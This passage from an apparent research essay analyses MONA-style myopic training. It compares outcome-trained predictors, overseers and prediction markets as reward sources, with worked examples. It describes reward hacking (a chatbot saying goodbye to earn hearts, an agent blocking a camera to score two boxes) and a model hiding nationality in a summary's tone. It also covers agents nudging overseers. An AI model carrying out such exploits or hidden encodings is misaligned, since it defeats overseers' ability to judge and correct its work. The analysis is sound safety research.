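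In a simplified example, a recommendation raises the chance of playing one show by 20 percentage points and the chance of playing a second show by 10 points. A first listen leads to an average of 2 more days of listening for the first show and 12 for the second. Counting today, the first show scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 days and the second scores 0.1 × 13 = 1.3 days. The older system would recommend the first show, whereas the newer one would recommend the second.

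In one A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product, the new score increased listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days. A larger test also found improvements across the whole app, so the recommendations did not merely take listening time from other shows. Maystre and colleagues report no exploit. The target did capture long-term listening habits, but more days of listening may not always mean a more satisfied listener.

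The project also shows how hard it is to learn from distant outcomes. One recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening, and the researchers compare measuring it to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on lifetime health. They made the problem manageable by assuming that a recommendation matters only through its effect on listening to the recommended show. Their offline experiments suggest that this assumption reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method. The project needed expertise to choose the assumption, though not to label the data.

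New shows have no 60-day records at all. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Spotify uses for these shows. A model trained on older shows estimates how engaging a new one will be over 60 days. It revises this estimate during use as data on listeners' behaviour comes in, so it is not a fixed predictor.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) started from long-term outcomes at Pinterest, an app for collecting pictures and ideas, but trained on short-term ones. The researchers predicted which people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% were. The model's predictions were only moderately accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is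 perfect, but they helped identify which behaviour goes with a lasting return. Saving pictures and exploring related ones were good signs. Looking briefly at many topics was a bad sign once the researchers accounted for how many pictures a person had seen.

The team then trained the recommender to predict these good signs within the same session and to favour pictures likely to lead to them. Month-long A/B tests showed small but statistically significant gains. For example, one reward for deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home feed, search, related pictures and notifications. The team used retention to help select the rewards, but the recommender does not predict retention itself, so its target is only indirectly long-term.

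One of these rewards penalized pictures that people opened and closed within a second, which usually suggests disappointment. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed falling engagement and retention among less active users. Wang and colleagues traced this to the threshold, since less active users often closed a picture sooner even when they went on to do something useful. With a threshold of half a second for these users, the trends turned positive for both groups. The recommender had been following a measure that scored individual recommendations badly, so this was not a multi-step exploit, and not clearly an exploit at all.

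### Predicted hearts for a chatbot

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get one. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one. The model takes the state (up to ten earlier turns and the user's latest message) and the action (the reply) and gives the probability of a heart, so it can score a new reply immediately.

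Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on the predictor's scores, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then used the predictor as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They combined it with one reward for helpfulness and one for safety, both based on the judgements of expert annotators, and tried three weights for predicted hearts. Training scored single replies, so an early reply received no reward for a heart on a later one.

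| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful, but the model began to say goodbye for no good reason. In some conversations, mostly those where the user's messages were unclear, the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. The researchers found the likely cause in their training data, where replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. People often give a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, even though the ending isn't what made it pleasant.

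Each goodbye earned a high score by itself, so this was a single-step reward hack. The training was in effect already myopic, but that did not prevent the hack. The predictor was right about what it measured, since users gave 28% more hearts, but it did not capture the intended outcome, which was a conversation that served the user well.

The target wasn't long-term either. Han and his co-authors chose hearts partly because they correlate with later use of the chatbot. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. This correlation across users doesn't show that training a chatbot to collect hearts makes more users stay. The researchers warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies, and they leave training on those signals to future work.

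### The case for learning from outcomes

Supporters of outcome-trained predictors can argue that data on real outcomes can correct experts' mistakes. In the newspaper experiment, the researchers had expected discounts to do little for subscribers who were unlikely to cancel. The policy learned from the data gave discounts to many high-risk subscribers, as expected, but also to a surprisingly large share of some very low-risk groups. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that targeting by risk alone misses some subscribers worth targeting. An overseer who shared the researchers' expectation would have given the discounts for low-risk subscribers a low score, and MONA has no step at which later revenue would correct that score.

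Sigerson and colleagues collect several cases in which the early effect of a change was the reverse of its later effect. Facebook stopped sending less relevant notifications, and people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, and watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown after three months. When Facebook removed quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Removing the filters against clickbait and pages full of advertising had the largest effect. A predictor fitted to the later results could learn to prefer the better option in each case. But these cases are also evidence for human foresight, because somebody had designed the filters before the two-year results existed.

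The other advantage is that no expert has to label the data. Each subscriber's decision to renew or cancel provides a label, whereas an overseer may need hours to judge one step of a long task. Han and colleagues add that expert annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. This argument is strongest where the outcome is what people care about, as revenue was for the newspaper. For a chatbot, someone still has to decide whether hearts, return visits or something else should count as success, and a poor choice affects every label.

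The forecasts don't have to be exact either. An agent that picks the best of several actions only needs to know how they rank, and a forecast may still rank them correctly even if it is wrong about the size of every effect. Sigerson and colleagues report that at Netflix, a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 A/B tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that the extra tests a company can run in the time saved outweigh the loss of reliability.

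This record is good, but it comes from changes that people designed, mostly one at a time and without searching for the change that would raise the forecast most. The experts at the workshop considered forecasts reliable only for changes similar to those in the records. For example, an index built from experiments on notifications could be badly wrong about experiments on ranking. Most of the experts preferred to learn the link between early signals and outcomes from randomized long-term experiments, because correlations in ordinary records may not be causal. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, several methods using ordinary records gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

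Few companies have run enough long-term experiments to fit a predictor to real outcomes, and the experiments they have run are a biased sample. Platforms usually stop an experiment when it is going badly, so they have much less long-term data on harmful changes than on good ones. A predictor fitted to this data therefore learns from the fewest examples of the actions that matter most for safety. An overseer has an advantage here because a person can recognize that an action would be disastrous even if there is no record of anyone trying it.

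## How a multi-step exploit can be paid one step at a time

An agent trained on a fixed predictor's forecasts is just as short-sighted as one trained on an overseer's. Farquhar and colleagues prove that short-sighted training removes the incentive to set up later exploits, and their proof covers both cases. But a predictor can still reward the first step of an exploit, because its scores are based on old records. The proof doesn't rule this out, since it concerns what an agent can gain by influencing later events.

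### Causal influence diagrams

The proof uses causal influence diagrams. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to work out what a trained system has reason to influence. Arrows in the diagrams run from causes to effects and never form a loop. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and utility nodes stand for whatever training maximizes. The remaining nodes stand for other facts about the world.

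One of their examples is a recommender that picks posts for a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts influence clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also influence clicks indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the recommender to pick posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

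An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if its influence on *X* makes a difference to its utility. Formally, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision *d*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes before it decides. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from its actual choice. On the left, *X* takes the value that *d* would have given it, while everything else follows from the actual choice. For example, suppose a user sees a harmless post but holds the opinions that a polarising post would have produced. If those opinions change how often the user clicks, the recommender has a control incentive on the user's opinions.

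Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive can be ruled out without calculating these expectations. A diagram admits a control incentive on *X* if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision to a utility node through *X*. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least some of the numerical relationships that the arrows could stand for. The absence of such a path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, while the presence of one shows that the incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

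The test covers diagrams with a single decision, but an episode contains many. The usual solution is to analyse one action at a time and treat later actions as ordinary events that follow a fixed policy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this with the policy the agent currently expects to follow later.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper compares the agent's incentives when it takes a single action $a_i$:

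- Under ordinary RL, it has a control incentive on every state and reward from step *i* to the final step *T*.
- Under MONA, it has a control incentive on the state $s_i$, the environment's reward $r^I_i$ and the approval $r^A_i$, but not on any later state or reward.

In the paper's diagram, an arrow runs from $a_i$ to $s_i$, so $s_i$ is the state that the action produces, not the state in which the agent chose it.

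For ordinary RL, every later reward $r_j$ is a utility node, because training credits $a_i$ with all of them. A path leads to each one:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

This path passes through every state up to step *j*, so the diagram admits a control incentive on all of them and on the reward itself. For MONA, only two utility nodes belong to the action:

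$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^I_i \qquad\qquad a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow r^A_i$$

The action still affects later states and rewards, but no path leads from them to either utility node, so the agent has no control incentive on them.

The test shows that the diagrams admit the incentives in the list, but not that every agent has them. This doesn't weaken the argument for safety, which relies only on the other half of the theorem, that there are no incentives on later states and rewards.

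The proof requires only that no arrow lead from a later state into the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the episode ends before giving approval, a path runs from the action through all the later states to $r^A_i$, and the incentives return. The agent also keeps its incentive to influence the approval itself, since, as Farquhar and colleagues note, it can still gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

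### A predictor with the same diagram

Suppose designers replace the overseer with a fixed outcome-trained predictor. Its forecast takes the place of $r^A_i$ and, like approval, depends on the current state and action. It also depends on the old records, which the agent's current actions cannot alter. No arrow leads from a later state into the score, so the same proof shows that the theorem holds for the predictor too.

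Everitt and colleagues recommend using a predictor to fix their recommender. Instead of rewarding actual clicks, the designers reward the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer raises the reward, so the control incentive disappears. Farquhar and colleagues describe this design as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

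Everitt and colleagues warn that this remedy requires the model to predict what the original user would click, excluding any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. If people in the records read a series of angry posts and then clicked on more of them, a model fitted to the whole series may score angry posts highly for that reason. The diagram looks the same whether or not this has happened. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

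The definition of a control incentive also leaves out side effects. Even if every optimal policy pushes a variable in the same direction, there is no control incentive on that variable when no path runs through it to utility. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require, for safety, that the sensitive part of the world be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. This condition failed in their simulation of content recommendation because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. So removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

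They compare a stable but vulnerable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. An outcome-trained predictor can undo this protection. If its records include people opening the box, it may give each correct press a high score because the box often opened afterwards. An agent that collects these scores will open the box one press at a time, even though it never has an incentive to open it.

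### A worked example

Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which the agent should push exactly one box into a hole, has an exploit of this kind. A camera ends the episode as soon as it detects a box going into the hole, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can get two boxes in. The measured reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each step. The designers' own rule, which the agent never sees, counts the first box as 1 and a second as −1.

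The step counts and probabilities below are invented. The agent is at a point where two routes part:

- The direct route takes 4 steps and puts one box in the hole. It scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 under both rules.
- The detour starts by moving a box towards the camera and takes 12 steps. In the logs it ended with two boxes in the hole with probability *p*, and otherwise with one.

A predictor fitted to the measured return gives the first step of the detour

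$$(1 - p)(1 - 0.12) + p\,(2 - 0.12) = 0.88 + p$$

This exceeds 0.96 once *p* is above 0.08, so training on this score favours the detour if more than 8% of the detours in the logs ended in the exploit. The agent receives the score for its first step, long before a second box reaches the hole, and training passes no later reward back to that step.

An overseer who sees the trick and applies the designers' rule subtracts a point for the second box, so the detour scores 0.88 − *p*. An overseer who has never thought of blocking the camera sees the detour only as a slow way to deliver one box, and gives it 0.88. Both give the direct route 0.96, so the agent takes that route with either overseer. The table adds three variations and shows the scores for *p* = 0.1.

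| Source of the forecast | Score for the detour | Score if *p* = 0.1 | Route the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of the measured outcome | 0.88 + *p* | 0.98 | Detour |
| The same predictor, with no exploit in its logs | 0.88 | 0.88 | Direct |
| Predictor of the intended outcome | 0.88 − *p* | 0.78 | Direct |
| Overseer who sees the trick | 0.88 − *p* | 0.78 | Direct |
| Overseer who misses the trick | 0.88 | 0.88 | Direct |
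| Person asked only for the measured outcome | 0.88 + *p* | 0.98 | Detour |

The 8% threshold depends on how much the exploit raises the measured return and how much the detour lowers it. If the exploit adds *G*, the detour subtracts *c*, and the exploit appears in a fraction *p* of the recorded detours, the predictor scores the detour higher when *pG* is greater than *c*. An exploit that adds ten times as much, with the same *c*, would need to appear in only 0.8% of the recorded detours.

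### How a rare exploit becomes a habit

The agent can also end up exploiting the camera much more often than the old agent did in the logs. Suppose all the detours in the logs are alike until the first box drops into the hole behind the blocked camera. The old agent then pushed in a second box one time in ten. The predictor scores this push about a point higher than anything else the agent could do there, so the new agent learns to make it every time. Its detour now has a measured return of 1.88 but is worth −0.12 under the designers' rule, compared with an average of 0.78 for the old agent's detours under the same rule.

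The theory of learning from fixed records explains this jump. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value of each action under a given policy. A predictor of the measured return does this for the logging policy, the one that produced the records. Policy improvement trains an agent to prefer actions with high values. Training on a fixed predictor amounts to one round of each. The new agent improves on the logging policy in every state at once, so it both takes the first step of the detour and finishes the exploit.

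A second round would remove the 8% threshold. If *p* is 0.05, the detour scores 0.93 in the first round, so the agent takes the direct route. But the first round also teaches the agent to push in the second box whenever it is behind a blocked camera. If the developers then re-estimate the detour's value under this new policy, they get 1.88, and after a second round of improvement the agent takes the detour. They don't need new episodes, because many algorithms can estimate a new policy's value from the old logs. Alternating between estimating a policy's value and improving the policy is called policy iteration, and it can find an exploit that was too rare in the logs to score well at first. Keeping the predictor fixed is therefore a safeguard, but only against rare exploits.

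A single round can still teach an agent a lot. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one round with repeated rounds on simulated robots. With logs from a moderately good policy for a hopping robot, one round scored 83.3, while alternating the two steps many times scored 54.2. They attribute the lower score to errors in the value estimates, which repeated rounds exploit and amplify. With logs of random behaviour from another robot, one round scored 6.9 and the repeated version scored 16.3. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) also notes that a single improvement step does not generally guarantee the best possible behaviour.

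These tests measured how well robots moved, not whether they cheated, but the same should hold for exploits. Random behaviour rarely completes a long exploit, so a predictor fitted to it will seldom reward the setup. Fitting the predictor to logs from a capable agent trained with ordinary RL on the same measured reward is much more dangerous. Ordinary RL learns to block the camera in this environment, so *p* in its logs could be close to 1.

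Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA could still reach an exploit by accident if every step happened to look best to the overseer. A predictor of measured outcomes scores steps highly because they led to the exploit in the logs, so the agent can learn the exploit without such an accident.

### Exploits missing from the logs

If nobody in the logs ever got two boxes into the hole, *p* is 0. An accurate predictor then gives the detour 0.88, and the agent takes the direct route. The predictor's design is no better than before, but its records contain no two-box outcomes on which to base a higher reward. In this respect it resembles an overseer who misses the trick.

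The protection depends on the predictor's accuracy on actions it has rarely or never seen. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) explain in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that value estimates for such actions can rely on extrapolation. An overestimate of just over 0.08 would be enough to make the detour look better than the direct route. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many actions is also especially likely to pick one the predictor has overestimated.

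Developers often counter this by penalizing the agent for moving away from the recorded actions. Choi and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty for a standard algorithm on nine simulated robot tasks. The average score was 66.6 with strong penalties, 41.9 with intermediate ones and 19.3 with weak ones. The algorithm kept updating its value estimates during training, which can compound errors, so a fixed predictor might have done better.

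The weakly penalized robots mostly just failed. This is probably the usual result of extrapolation, because a multi-step exploit needs overestimates at several particular steps, and random errors seldom produce that pattern. Penalizing the agent for straying from the logs reduces the risk further, but it gives no protection when the logs already contain the exploit, since the agent can then carry it out with familiar actions.

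Developers may also overlook an exploit that the logs contain only in pieces. Suppose that in some episodes the old agent pushed a box in front of the camera and then ran out of time. In others, a box was already in front of the camera at the start, and the agent got two boxes into the hole. A predictor fitted only to how whole episodes ended might give the blocking step a low score, because no recorded episode with that step ended well. But many methods, including the one that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use, estimate the value of an action from the value of the state it leads to. Such a method would give the blocked-camera state a high value because of the second group of episodes, and would therefore give a high value to the step that blocks the camera. Searching the logs for complete exploits would not reveal the problem, because no episode contains one.

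### Changing what the predictor forecasts

A predictor can instead learn the intended outcome. For Camera Dropbox, the developers could score each recorded episode by their own rule. The predictor would then give the detour 0.88 − *p*, the same score that the overseer who sees the trick gives it. More examples of the exploit would lower this score.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* includes a predictor of this kind, made up of two models fitted to recorded episodes. One estimates the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the hack, and the reward is the first minus the second. In the worked example, the direct route would score 1 and the detour (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*, if a detour with only one box counts as intended. Any recorded exploit would make the detour score lower than the direct route. With no recorded exploits, the two routes would tie, because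 this reward doesn't penalise wasted steps.

The difficulty is getting the labels. In a small grid world, a few lines of code can check whether the agent has hacked the reward. In open-ended work, a reviewer has to recognize the exploit in the records, and one who misses it will label it a success. The predictor is then trained on another measured outcome instead of the intended one, and it learns to reward the steps that set up the exploit. An overseer who misses the exploit doesn't have this problem, because they judge the first step in advance, without seeing the impressive result.

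Designers can also leave the measured reward alone and remove the exploit from the forecast. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose calculating an action's value as if the sensitive part of the world had developed the way it would after some default action. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path gives a reward of 1. Pushing the person into a river gives no reward, but the short path then gives 10. A predictor fitted to the logs of an agent that pushed the person and then took the short path would give the push a score of 10. If the calculation assumes that the person stays on the path, the push gains nothing and the agent takes the long path.

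Designers using this method in Camera Dropbox would assume that the camera's view stays clear. The first box then ends the episode on both routes, so the detour scores 0.88 regardless of what happened in the logs. Designers don't have to label any episodes, but they do have to know in advance that an agent might tamper with the camera. They generally also need a simulator, because experiments alone cannot establish these values when effects last more than one step.

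### Who forecasts and what they forecast

The overseer's forecast and the predictor's forecast of the measured outcome differ in who makes them and what they predict. A setup step earns extra reward only if the forecast includes the later payoff and counts it as a success. Otherwise, the agent stays on the direct route.

The overseer who sees the trick and the predictor of the intended outcome both protect against the exploit because of what they forecast. Both forecasts take the second box into account and count it as a loss, so it doesn't matter that one comes from a person and the other from a statistical model.

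When the overseer misses the trick, the protection comes from the choice of forecaster. This overseer would give the detour 0.88 even if the designers had asked for a forecast of the measured return, because the overseer doesn't foresee the second box. A predictor whose logs lack the exploit is safe for the same reason.

A person who is asked to forecast only the measured outcome has neither protection. If they understand the trick and forecast the number of points honestly, they will give the detour 0.88 + *p*, just as the predictor does. Traders in a prediction market that pays out on the measured result would have the same reason to favour the detour. Human judgement prevents the exploit only if people judge what the designers want, or if they don't foresee the payoff.

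An overseer who judges the intended outcome has a further advantage over a predictor of the measured outcome. The overseer's score for the detour falls from 0.88 to 0.88 − *p* if the overseer finds out about the trick, whereas the predictor's score rises to 0.88 + *p* if the trick appears in its logs.

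## Rewards that mix an overseer's judgement with outcome information

Many rewards combine an overseer's judgement with information about outcomes. For example, an overseer might open a prediction market, finish the task in a simulator, or remember how similar actions turned out. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The order mainly reflects how much the approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves. They expect greater dependence to raise observed rewards, partly through exploits, and to reduce safety, because training can then find strategies that people struggle to understand. They give reasons for this order but leave testing the whole range to future work.

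### Six ways to construct approval

All six scores estimate how an episode will turn out after a given action:

$$r^A(s_t, a_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\, R \mid s_t, a_t \,\right]$$

$\mu$ stands for whoever finishes the episode after the action, and $R$ for the result. The constructions differ in who finishes the episode and whether someone imagines or observes the result.

In Camera Dropbox, suppose whoever finishes the episode pushes in a second box with probability *q*. As in the earlier example, the detour past the camera then has an average measured return of 0.88 + *q*, which beats the direct route's 0.96 once *q* exceeds 0.08.

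In the safest construction, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves of an action if it would help. Outcomes affect the reward only through the overseer's general knowledge. An overseer who would never push in a second box gives the detour 0.88, even if they know the trick and count points honestly, because they are forecasting their own conduct. The overseer may still approve an exploit's early steps if those steps also look useful for an honest plan. But the agent gets no credit for starting anything the overseer could not finish, such as a good first step in a proof that the overseer cannot see how to complete.

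Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too conservative, since people can often judge a plan that they could not have made or carried out. The overseer can instead predict how useful an action will be if the agent does the rest, without observing what the agent then does. They expect this approach to be right in many cases, and they classify the rewards in their main experiments this way. However, it relies more on the overseer's forecasts. For example, an overseer who knows that the agent will push in a second box, and who counts only points, would now favour the detour.

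To allow still more strategies, the overseer can delegate the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. The agent's plans then have to make sense to that predictor, but not necessarily to the overseer. Nobody looks at the outcome of the current episode. However, delegating creates a principal-agent problem, because people hired to act for the overseer may have their own interests and may not pass on everything that matters. Training can therefore reward an exploit if the predictor foresees its payoff but doesn't tell the overseer that the payoff is unwanted.

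The overseer can also finish the episode, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and base the approval on the reward they achieve. The approval then depends on a measured outcome, although the agent's later actions do not affect it. Exploits that the overseer is very unlikely to complete still earn nothing, but the overseer may complete one without realizing it. For example, if the camera is blocked, the overseer might think that the first box failed to register and push in another. If this happened more than 8% of the time, the agent would learn the detour. It would also learn to leave the boxes where the overseer is most likely to make this mistake, since training rewards it for nudging the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues observed this kind of nudging in the loan task, where a fixed copy of the model finished the episode.

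In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, a member of the MONA project described a similar scheme for a language model's reasoning. A strong model proposes a step, a weaker model finishes the task from there, and the strong model receives the resulting reward. The commenter thought this would tie training more closely to real outcomes than MONA does. It would also need more data, and the strong model might manipulate the weak one into completing a multi-step hack.

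If the agent itself finishes the episode in a simulator, little of MONA's protection remains. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. The agent is only protected from learning exploits that the simulator leaves out. For example, if the simulated camera can see through boxes, the agent gains nothing by blocking it with one. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing, but note that developers could just as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.

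In the extreme case, the overseer lets the real episode run and bases approval on the rewards that followed, which recreates ordinary RL, including its multi-step exploits.

The order is only approximate. For example, a careful overseer who finishes the episode in a simulator will seldom push in a second box. Traders who earn money by forecasting points, and who know that the agent always pushes in a second box, would value the detour at 1.88. Here the outcome the overseer observes is safer than the market's forecast, even though the market comes earlier in the list.

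### Conversations that an AI plays out

Chatbots trained on ratings of single replies tend to answer a vague request at once instead of asking what the user wants. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried to change this by scoring each reply according to a simulated continuation of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays a user who has a goal. In the versions trained online, which means on fresh simulations during training, the model being trained plays the assistant. The score for a reply $m_j$ is

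$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g) \,\right]$$

where $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the reply, $t^f_j$ is the simulated continuation and $g$ is the user's goal. The conversation's value $R^*$ has three parts: success at the task, a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was (from 0 to 1), and a penalty of up to 1 for length. To save computing time, the simulation stops after a set number of further turns.

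In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The assistant can write the code immediately, guessing whether to convert the text to lower case and drop common words, or it can ask the user about such choices first. A language model that judged the helpfulness of each reply in isolation preferred the code. The questions scored much higher in the simulated conversations, because the code that followed them was correct.

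Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, on such scores. The table compares one of the online versions with the original model given only an instruction to ask questions.

| Task | Measure of success | Success, instructed | Success, trained | Interactivity, instructed | Interactivity, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | Similarity to a target article | 35.0 | 36.8 | 62 | 92 |
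| Writing code | Tests passed (%) | 11.0 | 13.0 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics | Correct answers (%) | 12.5 | 16.5 | 46 | 60 |

These tests used the same kind of simulated user as the training, so a model that had only learned the simulated user's habits might have done well. A study with 201 people is a better check. Each participant wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model.

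CollabLLM is a working example of letting an AI play out the episode. Training scores each reply partly by what the model and the simulated user do afterwards, so it can reward a multi-step exploit that succeeds before the simulation ends. If the model learned to make the simulated user recite its instructions, which describe the whole problem, that request would score highly because of the later turns, even though human users have no such instructions. A simulator's errors can therefore create exploits as well as exclude them. Wu and colleagues report no such exploit, and the results with real people suggest that the model learned something useful.

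However, the assistant may have learned to ask too many questions. On a separate test of question answering, a version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. But it directly answered only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%. One participant in the user study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

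Wu and colleagues also compared simulated continuations with three rewards based only on the immediate reply. The simulated continuations generally worked better, and simulating two further turns gave a good balance between quality and cost. But none of the three immediate rewards used a judge's forecast of how useful the reply would be later. A judge can see without a simulation that a question helps when a request is vague, so an overseer's forecast might have done as well. The comparison therefore supports including foresight in the reward, but doesn't show whether that foresight has to come from simulated conversations.

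### Where an outcome-trained predictor belongs

Farquhar and colleagues don't list a predictor fitted to old outcomes, but it seems to fit the formula for approval. Such a predictor estimates the outcome that would be measured if the old system finished the episode, so $\mu$ is the logging policy. In effect, it is a statistical substitute for letting a fixed policy finish the episode and measuring the outcome.

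The predictor's place therefore depends on whose behaviour is in the records. If careful people produced them, the predictor resembles an overseer who finishes the task personally, and it rewards only the exploits that those people completed, knowingly or not. If an AI agent produced them, the predictor resembles an AI playing out the episode. The table places it between these two cases. In each row, *q* is the chance that whoever finishes the episode pushes in a second box.

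| Source of the approval | Who finishes the episode | Score for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer forecasts their own play | Overseer, in imagination | 0.88 |
| Overseer forecasts the action's value | Agent, in imagination | 0.88 − *q*, or 0.88 if the overseer misses the trick |
| Market that pays out on points | Agent, as traders foresee it | 0.88 + *q* |
| Overseer plays it out | Overseer | 0.88 + *q*, with *q* usually small |
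| Outcome-trained predictor | Old system, in the records | 0.88 + *q* |
| AI plays it out in a simulator | Agent | 0.88 + *q*, or 0.88 if the simulator leaves out the trick |
| Real episode | Agent | 0.88 + *q* |

The predictor is less safe than an AI in a simulator in that its records come from the real environment, so they can include exploits that depend on details a simulator would leave out. It is safer in that a fixed predictor's records don't change when the current agent discovers a new exploit, whereas the agent's own simulated episodes would show the payoff immediately. With records from a capable AI agent, the two methods seem about equally risky.

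The predictor ranks below the research team and the market, though one could argue for placing it beside them because it only makes forecasts, is never given the current episode's outcome, and has the same causal diagram as an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues rank delegation third because the agent's plans still have to make sense to whoever makes the forecasts. A statistical model can give a step a high score merely because high rewards followed similar steps, whether or not anyone can explain why. Farquhar and colleagues' blog post also rules out rewards for single steps that are "reverse-engineered from outcomes", which fairly describes this predictor's rewards.

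A predictor of the intended outcome deserves a higher place, provided that the people who label the records recognize the exploits.

### The disagreement over prediction markets

Farquhar and colleagues have made conflicting statements about prediction markets. In their paper, they explain how to implement approval and list markets, forecasting tournaments and entire research projects among the acceptable options. They say the main thing to avoid is using the actual outcome of an agent's actions. Their January 2025 blog post also allows a market, as well as a language model's assessment of an action's future value. Later in the paper, however, they rank markets below an overseer's own forecast and use the loan task to show what can go wrong.

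In that task, the model summarises a loan application and then decides on the loan from its own summary. The designers do not want nationality to influence the decision, but they built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Suppose the overseer opens a market on each summary, with a contract that pays 1 if the decision earns the reward. For a neutral summary, the contract should trade at about 0.70. If the model has hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, traders may notice this and expect the model to use it, which would push the price towards 1. The overseer would then see the high price and approve, and training would reinforce the hidden code.

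The traders in this example predicted the reward correctly and did not lie. The market paid them for that prediction and gave them no reason to add that the designers would object.

A reader of the blog post raised a related concern that traders might correctly guess that the agent's steps will lead to whatever counts as a good outcome without understanding how. The MONA team replied by pointing to the loan example, and agreed that with a market one can no longer accurately claim that individual humans understand the strategy. About three months after publishing the paper, the team took a firmer position, writing that an overseer must not use a highly accurate simulator, such as a prediction market, to look into the future and then rate the result. This rule would exclude even a market whose forecasts a human evaluates carefully, because an agent could aim for outcomes that people rate highly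 but would not want if they understood them.

These statements differ in what they require. The more permissive ones require that nobody has observed what the action led to, and a market meets this requirement because it only forecasts. The stricter ones require that a trusted human can follow how the action leads to a good result, and a price doesn't provide that understanding.

The stricter test is better at keeping out multi-step exploits. A perfect market in the current agent's measured return would score each action at the average credit it would receive under ordinary RL. Training would still optimize only one step ahead, but the scores would already include each action's later effects on measured return. The permissive test is also hard to apply consistently. A trader could make money by fitting a model to old outcomes, and the market price would then contain the reverse-engineered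 rewards that the blog post rules out.

Designers could have the market pay out on the verdict of a later audit instead of the measured reward. Traders would then lose money by overlooking an exploit that the auditors will catch, but they would have no reason to care about one the auditors will miss. A research team can be safer than a market because the overseer can ask it to explain its forecast and list ways the plan might be unwanted. This helps only to the extent that the team is candid and the overseer can understand the explanation.

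### Overseers who learned from outcomes

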